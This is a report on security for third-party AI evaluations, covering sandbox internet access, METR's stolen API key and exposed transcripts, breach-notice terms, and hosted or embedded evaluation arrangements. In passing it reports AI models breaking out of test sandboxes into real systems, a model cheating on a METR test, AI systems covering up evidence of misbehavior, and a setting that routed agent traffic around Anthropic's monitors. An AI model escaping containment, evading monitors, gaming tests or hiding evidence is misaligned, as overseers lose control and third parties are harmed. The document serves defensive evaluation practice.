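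The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify open access to the internet. A model that needs tools can use copies the evaluator has loaded into the sandbox, and one that needs to research a target can search a stored set of web pages. Neither requires a connection to an outside server. The intrusions also added little to the measurements. Irregular itself concluded that they revealed nothing notable about any model's abilities, because the website was so poorly secured that most leading models could have broken into it.

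Simulation limits an evaluation more when the evaluator wants to know how a model would choose to behave. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a real network. More isolation won't solve this problem, and letting the model attack real third parties isn't acceptable.

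Anthropic allows exceptions to its offline rule case by case. If an evaluation of a pre-release model needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. This test is sensible because both sides can try out the relevant controls beforehand. AISI similarly now requires a positive justification for internet access.

But Anthropic hasn't defined "reliably", and its role in the decision gives it some control over a test that could make its model look more dangerous. An evaluator can limit this problem by requesting only the connections the test needs and giving a written reason for each. If Anthropic refuses, the evaluator should state in its report that the model worked offline and that the result may understate what the model can do with internet access.

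## Detecting and answering a breach

METR publicly described its security controls in February 2026, and someone stole one of its API keys the next month. In May, attackers probed its public systems while a flaw made some sensitive transcripts accessible to outsiders. METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either case, and it treats both as near misses. A web search found no other evaluator that has published such a detailed account of an attack by outsiders.

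### The stolen key in March

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, but the server held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet, behind a Google login.

The page was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written the code from the researcher's instructions. The code had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check stopped working, the page let everyone in. The page gave no warning and stayed open to the public for several days.

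METR suspects that the attacker found the page through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption. A new site usually appears in them soon after it goes online. An attacker can search them for site names that suggest AI agents, which often have a model API key stored nearby. This attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it.

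The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for controlling a server remotely. The attacker could have used it to return even after someone repaired the login page.

Over three weeks, the thief used model credits worth about $600,000. The developer, which METR hasn't named, had donated the credits, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the figure as their commercial value, not a direct loss. Security specialists call this kind of theft LLM-jacking. Hackers were still collecting AI access tokens for it in November, according to Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026).

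### Why nobody noticed for three weeks

The theft was hard to notice because its signs looked like METR's normal work. METR's evaluations use huge amounts of text, so high usage didn't look strange. Tests of pre-release models also produce many odd errors, including rate-limit errors, which appear when an account sends more requests than the developer allows. METR's staff were used to these errors, many of which turned out to be spurious, but at an organization that saw fewer of them, a burst might have led someone to ask who else was using the key.

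The internal usage dashboard didn't help because, at the time, it didn't show every user the data on rate-limited requests. The credits were free, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on this type of key. METR eventually realized that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation, but it hasn't explained what prompted someone to check.

### Setting a useful spending alert

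**Example: an alert at $5,000 a day**

If the thief spent the $600,000 evenly over 21 days, that was about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. An alert set at $5,000 a day would have gone off after about 4.2 hours, even if METR had made no requests of its own that day. If someone had then canceled the key at once, the thief would have spent less than 1% of the $600,000. The real spending may have been uneven, and a slow start would have given the thief more time before the alert.

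A fixed spending alert works badly for an evaluator because legitimate spending varies so much. METR (2026) estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits just to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Spread over a month, that would be about $13,300 a day, which would set off a $5,000 daily alert after nine hours every day. Staff would soon ignore the alert or raise the limit. With a $50,000 limit, the March thief could have kept spending throughout such an investigation without setting off the alert, because the combined spending would have been only about $41,900 a day.

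Comparing spending with researchers' scheduled runs works better. Before a run, each team would enter a start time, an end time and an expected cost, and the alert would go off when total hourly spending exceeded the plan by a set margin.

| | No run scheduled | $20,000 run over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending per hour | $0 | $833 |
| Alert level per hour | $100 | $1,042 (25% above plan) |
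| Spending per hour with the March thief | $1,190 | $2,024 |
| Time until the alert | About 5 minutes | About 31 minutes |

These times assume that the developer reports usage almost immediately. If it updates the figures once a day, the alert can't go off until the next update.

The alert has to use the developer's figures because requests made with a copied key don't go through the evaluator's proxy. An evaluator that sends all its requests through a proxy can also compare the proxy's count with the developer's. Any extra usage in the developer's count bypassed the proxy, and the comparison reveals it even if it is small compared with a large run. At METR, this comparison might have revealed the researcher's server before the thief found it, since requests from the server would also have shown up as extra usage.

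Spending alerts are much less useful against someone who wants only a few answers from a dangerous model, because a few hundred requests might cost almost nothing. For a key to a model without safeguards, the evaluator also needs an alert for the first request from an unfamiliar IP address.

### The exposed transcripts in May

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. METR turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

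One of those services was a website where anyone can read transcripts that METR has published. It included a tool for searching the site's database with SQL, a standard query language. The tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug let a carefully written query reach unpublished material, including the sensitive transcripts that somebody had put in the database by accident.

The attackers had tried the search tool in passing before METR knew about the campaign. METR took the tool offline with the other services but put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR then shut the tool down and paid the researcher a bounty.

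An evaluator that takes a service offline during an attack should test it before bringing it back online. The attackers didn't try this tool again, but more patient attackers might have.

METR has good reasons to think that the transcripts stayed private. It considers it highly unlikely that an attacker discovered the bug, worked out how to use it, found the sensitive transcripts and downloaded them, all without causing an error message. But this conclusion depends on METR's records of what the attackers did. METR has since begun to log database queries more fully, so the earlier records may have had gaps.

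### The response, step by step

METR responded to the March theft in roughly this order:

1. **Revoke access.** It traced the usage to the researcher's server and immediately withdrew all the researcher's access to METR's systems.
2. **Image the server.** It stopped the machine and made an exact copy of its contents, so that investigators could study the evidence later.
3. **Rotate the credentials.** It replaced every credential on the server. It also copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop.
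4. **Tell the developer.** It alerted the company whose models the thief had used, and kept it informed.
5. **Bring in outside investigators.** Calif, METR's security consultant, checked its findings and looked separately for other signs of intrusion. METR also searched its systems by hand and with AI agents. It found that the thief had taken only the one key.

This order was reasonable for a key to public models. If a key gives access to a pre-release model or one without safeguards, the evaluator should cancel it and phone the developer before doing anything else. Canceling a key takes minutes and doesn't disturb the evidence on the server. The developer can also block the key and may have records of the thief's requests.

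An exposed key still works after it is removed from view. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM, a popular open-source tool for AI developers, accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal systems. It removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code and release a version that stole users' credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times.

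After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face took many of the same steps as METR. It also rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which METR hasn't mentioned doing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. METR's system, by comparison, escalated unresolved alerts after 12 hours.

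### What METR changed

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| A METR key on a personal server | Clearer and broader rules on keeping credentials or data outside METR's own systems |
| A public page with a broken login | Security review for researchers who put applications online |
| Three weeks of unnoticed usage | Spending alerts where possible; monitoring for unusual use of keys; fewer false alarms |
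| A public tool connected to unpublished data | A separate environment for public services, cut off from internal systems |
| Incomplete monitoring | Fuller logs of database queries and API usage |
| More systems and permissions than necessary | Old systems shut down; credentials that expire sooner; narrower permissions |
| Limited security staff | A security lead, a planned full-time security engineer and more help from Calif |

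Separating the public services is probably the most useful of these changes, because a bug in a public website should no longer expose internal data. The separation won't help if somebody copies a sensitive transcript into the public environment by mistake, so METR still needs to check where each transcript goes.

Few evaluators could afford all of this. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. The page lists no further security incidents in posts up to November 5.

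Logs are useful only if nobody can tamper with them. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior and argued that organizations should treat monitoring tools as security-critical. An evaluator can send its logs to a separate system where neither the tested model nor someone using a stolen researcher account can change them.

### Breaches at companies that make evaluation tools

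No other third-party evaluator appears to have confirmed that outsiders broke into its systems. In the closest case, a group reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said in April that it was investigating. According to SiliconANGLE, the story's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. An earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, reportedly helped the group find Mythos. Mercor confirmed that breach, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

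Companies that sell software for testing AI applications have had two confirmed breaches. Their software stores the same kind of keys that evaluators hold, and an evaluator might use it, although these companies don't evaluate frontier models for developers.

On May 4, Braintrust learned that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' keys for AI models. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company emailed customers the next day with instructions and signs of intrusion to look for. Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in usage.

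In October, an intruder took 29 of the keys that Comet uses for OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) draws on Comet's disclosure of the theft. The intruder began with a key from an inactive user account that had no administrator rights, then exploited a flaw in the settings of Opik, Comet's evaluation platform. Comet hasn't described the method in full, but its fix makes users re-enter the model key whenever they change the address to which Opik sends requests. Before the fix, someone could probably have changed the address to their own server and waited for Opik to send it the key. Comet reports that the intruder didn't reach customers' data or keys.

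Running such a tool in-house doesn't remove the danger. Brinsa points out that standard installations of open-source Opik have no login, so anyone who can reach the system can change its settings. An evaluator should turn on authentication before storing a key there. It should also get the developer's agreement before putting keys to unreleased models in outside tools.

Comet learned of its breach from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. METR also depended on outsiders in May, for both the warning about the hackers and the report of the bug. An evaluator can make such reports more likely by publishing a security contact, having someone read the messages every day, and promising not to sue researchers who report flaws responsibly.

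### What a breach-notice clause should settle

OpenAI's published contract excerpts don't define a breach or set a deadline for reporting one. An evaluator and a developer can agree on both in a page or less. The time limits below are suggestions based on the cases above, not terms from a known contract.

The definition of an incident should include confidential material left open to outsiders, as well as any suspected misuse of a key. A clause that covered only "unauthorized access" might not have applied to METR's transcripts in May, because METR believes that nobody read them. The developer would still want to know that outsiders could have read them.

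The definition of a breach should also cover a tested model that acts outside the agreed scope, even if it does no damage. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October got no private data, but the developer of the models involved would have good reason to investigate. The definition should exclude ordinary background attacks, such as automated password guessing, unless they succeed or seem aimed at the developer's material. If the developer were notified of every such attack, it might overlook a serious one.

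The deadline for reporting an incident should run from when staff first suspect it, because confirming it can take weeks. The first notice can be limited to the name of the affected key or data, what has happened so far and whom to call.

If a breach exposes a key to a model that is non-public or lacks safeguards, one hour is a reasonable limit for the evaluator to notify the developer by phone. The attacker in the LiteLLM case was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of releasing the malicious version, so a 24-hour deadline could easily be too late. For other incidents, 24 hours should be enough. A written account could follow within 48 hours, which would give a developer with a 72-hour reporting duty in New York some time to prepare its own report.

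A supplier can take weeks to share the details of a breach when nobody enforces a short deadline. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel, which analyzed web traffic for the company, discovered on November 9, 2025, that an attacker had exported customer information. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on November 25. The dataset contained no API keys, so the delay did less harm than it could have done at an evaluator.

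The developer should name a contact, and a deputy, whom the evaluator can reach at any hour to report a breach. The developer should also warn the evaluator if it sees unusual use of the evaluator's keys. METR hasn't mentioned any such warning during the three weeks in March, although the developer ran the models that the thief was using.

The clause must also let the evaluator warn other people at risk. After its agents misbehaved on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, UK AISI told the company, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had interacted with. An evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement might hesitate to do this, especially if the facts would reveal which model it was testing. It should be free to give victims the technical details they need without naming the developer or the model.

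A breach may also put other clients at risk. If an intruder gets into a server that holds transcripts from four developers, the evaluator needs to notify all four, but the notices should not reveal which other developers have sent models for testing.

**Who may publish.** Irregular told the developers in late July that their models had broken into real systems during its tests, and it later confirmed that all the breaches had the same cause. The four developers disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). For much of that time, the breaches looked to the public like unrelated failures at different companies, although they came largely from one faulty test environment.

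METR showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes. The review probably helped protect confidential details, though readers can't tell what changed. METR published the account almost four months after the attacks in May and about five months after the theft in March.

A fair clause would let the developer check a draft for its own secrets and ask for a delay while someone repairs a flaw, but not block publication. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw, and the same limit would suit most evaluators. When an incident involves several developers, the limit should run from the first notice to any of them, so that the slowest company can't delay publication.

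## Choosing where the evaluation takes place

An evaluator can reduce what it has to protect by doing some of its work on other people's systems. In March 2026, a thief stole a METR researcher's key from a personal server. If the researcher had worked only on the developer's computers, the key would not have been on that server. But the developer would have controlled the researcher's tools and could have watched every test.

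Evaluators have four main options. They can call the model from their own systems, log in to an environment that the developer hosts, run the test inside a trusted execution environment, or send staff to the developer's offices. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor that should keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator.

| Arrangement | Evaluator secures | Developer secures | What an attacker gains by breaching the evaluator | Main limit on tests |
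|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's own systems | API key, sandbox, transcripts, laptops | Weights and the servers that run the model | A working key, test questions and transcripts | No view of the developer's internal systems |
| Developer-hosted environment | Logins, staff, its own notes | Model, sandbox, transcripts, tools | A login that works until someone cancels it; notes | Only tools that the developer allows |
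| Trusted execution environment | Test questions and the key that decrypts them | Weights and the key that decrypts them | Test questions and results | Both sides must approve the test program in advance |
| Developer's premises and devices | Staff, plus notes and drafts kept at its own office | Rooms, devices, network and everything under assessment | Notes and drafts; perhaps a way in through the evaluator's staff or software | Only systems and people that the developer approves |

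### The evaluator's own systems

Working from its own office gives the evaluator the most freedom. It can pick its own tools, change a test halfway through and keep its notes where the developer can't read them.

The evaluator also takes on most of the risk, because it has to guard the key and, in a hacking test, contain the model. OpenAI attributed the July incidents at two of its testing partners to the partners' configurations and controls, combined with its models' growing abilities. A sandbox that contained an earlier model may therefore fail to contain a newer one, so an evaluator that hosts its own tests has to keep rebuilding its sandbox.

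Evaluators can't test some things from outside the developer. Apollo Research argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with remote access to an earlier checkpoint might have seen warning signs, but it still couldn't have examined the monitoring that OpenAI relied on to catch such behavior.

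### An environment the developer hosts

In this arrangement, researchers log in over the internet to a computer on the developer's network, preferably from a laptop that the developer manages. The model, the sandbox and the transcripts stay there. The developer can block downloads and have someone check each file before it leaves. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure facilities for research on health data already screen material this way. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms", where they can read each other's sensitive records but can't take them away.

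Someone who stole a researcher's login could read whatever that researcher can read and send requests to the model until someone noticed. Copying months of transcripts would be much harder than on the evaluator's own server. If the environment also checks the device, the login alone may not be enough to get in.

The developer can offer deeper access when the evaluation takes place on its own network, because nothing has to leave that network. For example, it can let the evaluator fine-tune a separate copy of the model, or supply a tool that reads the model's activations.

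When the developer hosts the evaluation, it also takes on the work of containment, which helps a small evaluator. A partner working in Anthropic's environment, for example, would presumably have to carry out fewer of Anthropic's containment practices itself. The developer's sandbox isn't necessarily better, though, since OpenAI's models got out of OpenAI's sandbox in July. The evaluator should still try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before it starts a run.

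The evaluator gives up some independence in exchange. The developer can see the test questions, and it may refuse to install software that the evaluator needs. If the evaluator wants to study the developer's internal safeguards, the developer may build a replica of them. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider would have trouble confirming that the replica matches the real systems, which change often as developers give models new tools and permissions.

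### Trusted execution environments

Developers want to keep their weights secret, and evaluators want to keep their test questions secret, partly so that developers can't train models on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an arrangement has to protect both sides, and it explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to do so. With a trusted execution environment, a test would work roughly like this:

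1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The host loads the program into the protected area. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built in.
3. The developer checks the signed fingerprint and then sends the key that decrypts the weights. The evaluator does the same for its encrypted test questions.
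4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only what both sides agreed to release, such as a score.

An attacker who broke into the evaluator's systems would find the questions and the scores but nothing that gives access to the model. Both sides still have to trust the chipmaker. Researchers have defeated protections of this kind, particularly when they had physical access to the machine. If the machine is in the developer's data center, the developer has that access, so the evaluator's questions are less safe than the design suggests.

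A program that releases only scores works for a fixed list of questions with known answers, but it works badly when a model may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's test, because a score doesn't show how the model got its answer. The program could release full transcripts instead, but then the evaluator would again have to store and protect them. Hacking tests are harder still, because the model needs a practice network. The two sides would have to fit the network inside the protected area or connect it from outside, and a connection creates another way for secrets to leak.

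A web search in early December 2026 found no published results from testing a frontier model in a trusted execution environment. In their January paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues judged that such privacy tools probably had to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone could rely on them at scale. They also considered the tools too burdensome to operate. For example, every party has to be online at the same time.

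An evaluator therefore shouldn't plan a pre-release test around this technology yet, but it could learn a lot from a trial with a small public model and questions it wouldn't mind having leaked.

### Working inside OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources.

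OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessments on November 16. In the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers |
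| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyzes with its own platform |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts; safety cases |

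Transluce has published the most detail about the conditions its embedded staff will work under. OpenAI must approve each person before the six-week pilot begins, and it can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. On OpenAI's devices, they may use some of Transluce's own tools and tests on the available models. They can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, but it can refuse. Transluce states that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

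OpenAI also lets Apollo Research's staff speak freely only with employees it has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If another employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

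In OpenAI's protocol for Apollo, "attestation" means OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an employee told an assessor. OpenAI's protocols do not use the term in its processor-related sense. Without that confirmation, Apollo can publish the information only if it can establish it independently. This lets OpenAI correct misunderstandings and discourages assessors from relying on casual remarks.

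These rules make accidental leaks less likely. An assessor who can't read Slack won't come across the release date of an unrelated product. But the rules also make it harder to learn about problems the agreement doesn't list. Von Arx objects that employees are often the ones who point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI's employees may be wary of talking anyway. Around the start of October, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* that the company had accused the three researchers of violating its protocols.

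Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment with "scoped rules of access". Apollo has since complained that OpenAI treats the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Working inside Anthropic

Anthropic started earlier, in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing one setting made Anthropic's system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an evaluator with only an API key could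 not have looked for it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access.

Broad access makes these six people more attractive targets than assessors who can open only a short list of approved files. If an attacker took over one of their Anthropic accounts, the damage would depend on the limits and alerts Anthropic applies to its own staff. METR can train its people and check their backgrounds, but it can't see unusual activity on Anthropic's network, so Anthropic has to watch for it.

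### The security case for embedding

Charnock and colleagues made the fullest argument for on-site work in a September paper led by the research nonprofit GovAI. They reason that a serious check of a developer's internal practices requires access to sensitive systems. Remote access puts credentials and other information at risk, especially if the evaluator's security is weak. On its own premises, the developer can require evaluators to use its laptops, work in secure rooms and be escorted. These controls reduce the risk of sharing each item, so the developer can show the evaluator more.

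The argument that embedded evaluators keep secrets better than remote ones relies on precedents from other industries. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office, and the inspectors can read its systems but not change them. In US facilities for highly classified information, visitors hand over their electronic devices, and those without clearance are escorted at all times. These precedents are reasonable, but they don't measure how often embedded AI evaluators leak information compared with remote ones. The early assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI showed that embedded work is feasible and can find things that outsiders miss, but neither tested whether it keeps secrets better.

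The argument is strongest for what the evaluator still stores. An intruder who broke into Transluce's systems during the pilot should find notes and drafts, but no key to an OpenAI model or large store of transcripts. The evaluator still needs the defenses it had before, because it will usually have other projects that run on API keys.

Much of the security benefit of on-site evaluation comes from using the developer's devices and network, rather than from being in its building. A remote researcher on a managed laptop can also leave the transcripts on the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could work remotely, as some employees do, but they expect better control on site. Working in the building makes it harder to photograph a screen or let a stranger watch over one's shoulder. A developer that can't host evaluators could get part of the benefit by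 lending them managed laptops.

**Evaluators as insiders.** Embedded evaluators see more sensitive information, some of it by accident, such as when they overhear a conversation at the next desk. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work, giving them only the permissions they need, and checking what they take away. They also recommend cooling-off periods before an evaluator may join a competitor. They suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

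Unlike an employee, who normally works for one developer at a time, an evaluator can work with several. METR, for example, has staff at Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI. A cooling-off period does not prevent information from passing between two current clients. The evaluator can reduce that risk by assigning different people to each developer and keeping their notes separate.

Cooling-off periods are also used to prevent conflicts of interest. For a year after leaving, certain senior US bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. This stops an examiner from going easy on a future employer, but it doesn't stop the examiner from taking the bank's secrets to a competitor. An evaluator that negotiates a cooling-off period with OpenAI or another developer should check whether it forbids joining the developer, its rivals, or both.

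Charnock and colleagues advise developers to log evaluators' activity and compare it with the approved scope. Developers need this monitoring to notice a stolen account, but the same logs show them which transcripts an evaluator keeps returning to, and therefore what the evaluator suspects. The team under evaluation could then prepare its defense or quietly fix the problem before the evaluator has finished.

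An evaluator can ask that only the developer's security staff see these logs, and that they share them with the assessed team only after a suspected breach. It can also keep its hypotheses and draft conclusions on its own systems, as long as they contain no material that has to stay on site.

The developer's control over data may matter even more than its ability to see the evaluators' work. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They couldn't query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had to ask how OpenAI had assembled the datasets it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps. Because there were so many records, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being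 on site made it easier to ask questions, but OpenAI still chose what they could examine.

Bank inspectors can usually demand what they need because the law gives them that power, whereas OpenAI's assessors are there by agreement and can only ask. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and explains that reason. Without such a term, a security agreement modeled on banking would place bank inspectors' restrictions on evaluators without giving them the inspectors' power to obtain information.

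Goodfire uses its own platform on the internals of OpenAI's models, and Transluce can use some of its own tools. If an attacker put malicious code in one of these tools, the evaluator could unknowingly bring it into the developer's offices. The developer should review the exact version of each tool before installing it, block automatic updates, and run the tool without an internet connection.

**Example: an assessor's email account**

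An attacker takes over the ordinary email account of a researcher working on site at an AI developer. The researcher's developer-issued laptop is in a locked room. The account contains only travel plans and meeting notes, but the notes include the name of an engineer who has been answering the researcher's questions.

Suppose an attacker writes to one of the developer's engineers from an embedded researcher's real email address and asks for a set of training records "to finish the analysis tonight". The engineer has shared similar records before and might well agree. The request fails if the developer requires employees to send material to evaluators only through its internal system. An attacker could try the same trick on a remote evaluator's contact, but an embedded evaluator usually has more contacts, and they are used to sharing more.

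**Staff time.** On-site work takes evaluators away from other projects. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, which is 24 person-months, or about a tenth of the annual capacity of an evaluator with 20 staff. Developers also have to spend time on vetting, devices and supervision, although Charnock and colleagues note that developers already do much of this for new employees.

### Which arrangement fits which access level

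The evaluator and the developer should first settle how much access the test needs. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while a significant increase in ability might require grey-box access. They think white-box access might suit a model with far greater abilities than the last one, especially if the decision to release it depends on the evaluation's result.

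The suggestions below follow from the strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement. An evaluator with unusually good or poor security might choose differently.

| What the test needs | Suggested arrangement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access with the usual safeguards | Evaluator's own systems | The key expires when the project ends |
| Black-box access with reduced safeguards | Evaluator's own systems if it can isolate and monitor the model; otherwise a developer-hosted environment | Someone can cancel access at any hour |
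| Grey-box access, such as word probabilities or fine-tuning | Developer-hosted environment | Fine-tuning uses a separate copy of the model |
| White-box access to activations or weights | Developer's premises, or a hosted environment with tools that can't export the weights | The developer reviews files before they leave |
| Internal monitors, permissions or training runs | Developer's premises | The agreement lists the systems included and explains how to request more |
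| Questions that the developer must not see | A trusted execution environment, once trials show that it works; until then, an API with a promise not to log requests | The evaluator accepts that it can't fully check the promise |

The table leaves out raw reasoning, which has no agreed access level. METR has received it through an API, so an evaluator with good controls doesn't need to be on site to read it.

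An evaluator can also combine arrangements within one project. It could study a model's internals at the developer's offices and keep a private set of questions at its own office, to put to the same model through an API. If the model behaves differently in the two settings, the evaluator should find out why before it relies on either result. The developer may have set up the two versions differently, or the model may have recognized one of the tests.

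## Protecting findings while keeping them publishable

An evaluator that works at a developer's offices can leave the transcripts and training records there, but it takes its conclusions away and usually wants to publish them. A careless report could give attackers or competitors much of the information they would otherwise have to steal.

Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026, a METR researcher found that changing a single setting routed an agent's traffic entirely around Anthropic's monitors. Publishing this before Anthropic fixed the flaw would have shown readers how to avoid the monitors. Other findings can reveal how a developer trains its models or when it plans to release one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some,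 such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Confidentiality rules can also let a developer hide unfavorable findings. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product. On a broad reading, that covers a finding that a safeguard failed. A developer with an unlimited right to redact could remove the finding, the evidence and any sign that something was missing. An evaluator therefore needs to settle in advance who decides on redactions, what grounds justify them, and what it may tell readers about them.

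### What the developers may remove

Anthropic has no veto over what METR's six embedded staff conclude, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It describes this power as narrow. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and its evaluators other than METR have more limited rights to publish.

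OpenAI's assessors publish their own reports too, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research and Transluce have each described their terms.

| Arrangement | Who controls the report | What the developer may redact | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Certain sensitive findings | METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports described the redactions |
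| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo publishes two reports | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | The conditions of the work, and how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

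Apollo's ban on redacting a finding simply because it is unfavorable is valuable, but a developer could get around it. An unfavorable finding usually rests on confidential evidence, and OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove that evidence. Readers would then see a serious conclusion with little support, and OpenAI could dispute it in public without releasing the evidence.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model deceived its testers, it could not publish that finding. Outside scrutiny of internal models matters a great deal, since the Hugging Face intrusion involved them. It is unclear from Transluce's announcement whether the results could be published if OpenAI later releases the model.

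Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the full findings will at least reach someone other than OpenAI's managers. Transluce must first raise any disagreement about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, it can approach the committee directly.

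The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but not of OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators escalate serious or unresolved concerns to such a body, and they name Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as another example. If the developer's oversight has failed, they want evaluators to take the most serious concerns to a government body. Transluce's published terms don't include escalation to government.

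Goodfire's arrangement is different because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's publications may not be a full account of what it found.

### The right to describe the limits

OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts made the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by them could have published a narrow report without explaining that the developer had narrowed it. Apollo and Transluce have both negotiated terms that avoid this problem.

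Apollo Research calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Its reports will list questions it could not assess. Apollo can also disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee said, and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce will publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. A reader could compare those conditions with another evaluator's, which is hard when each organization chooses what to mention.

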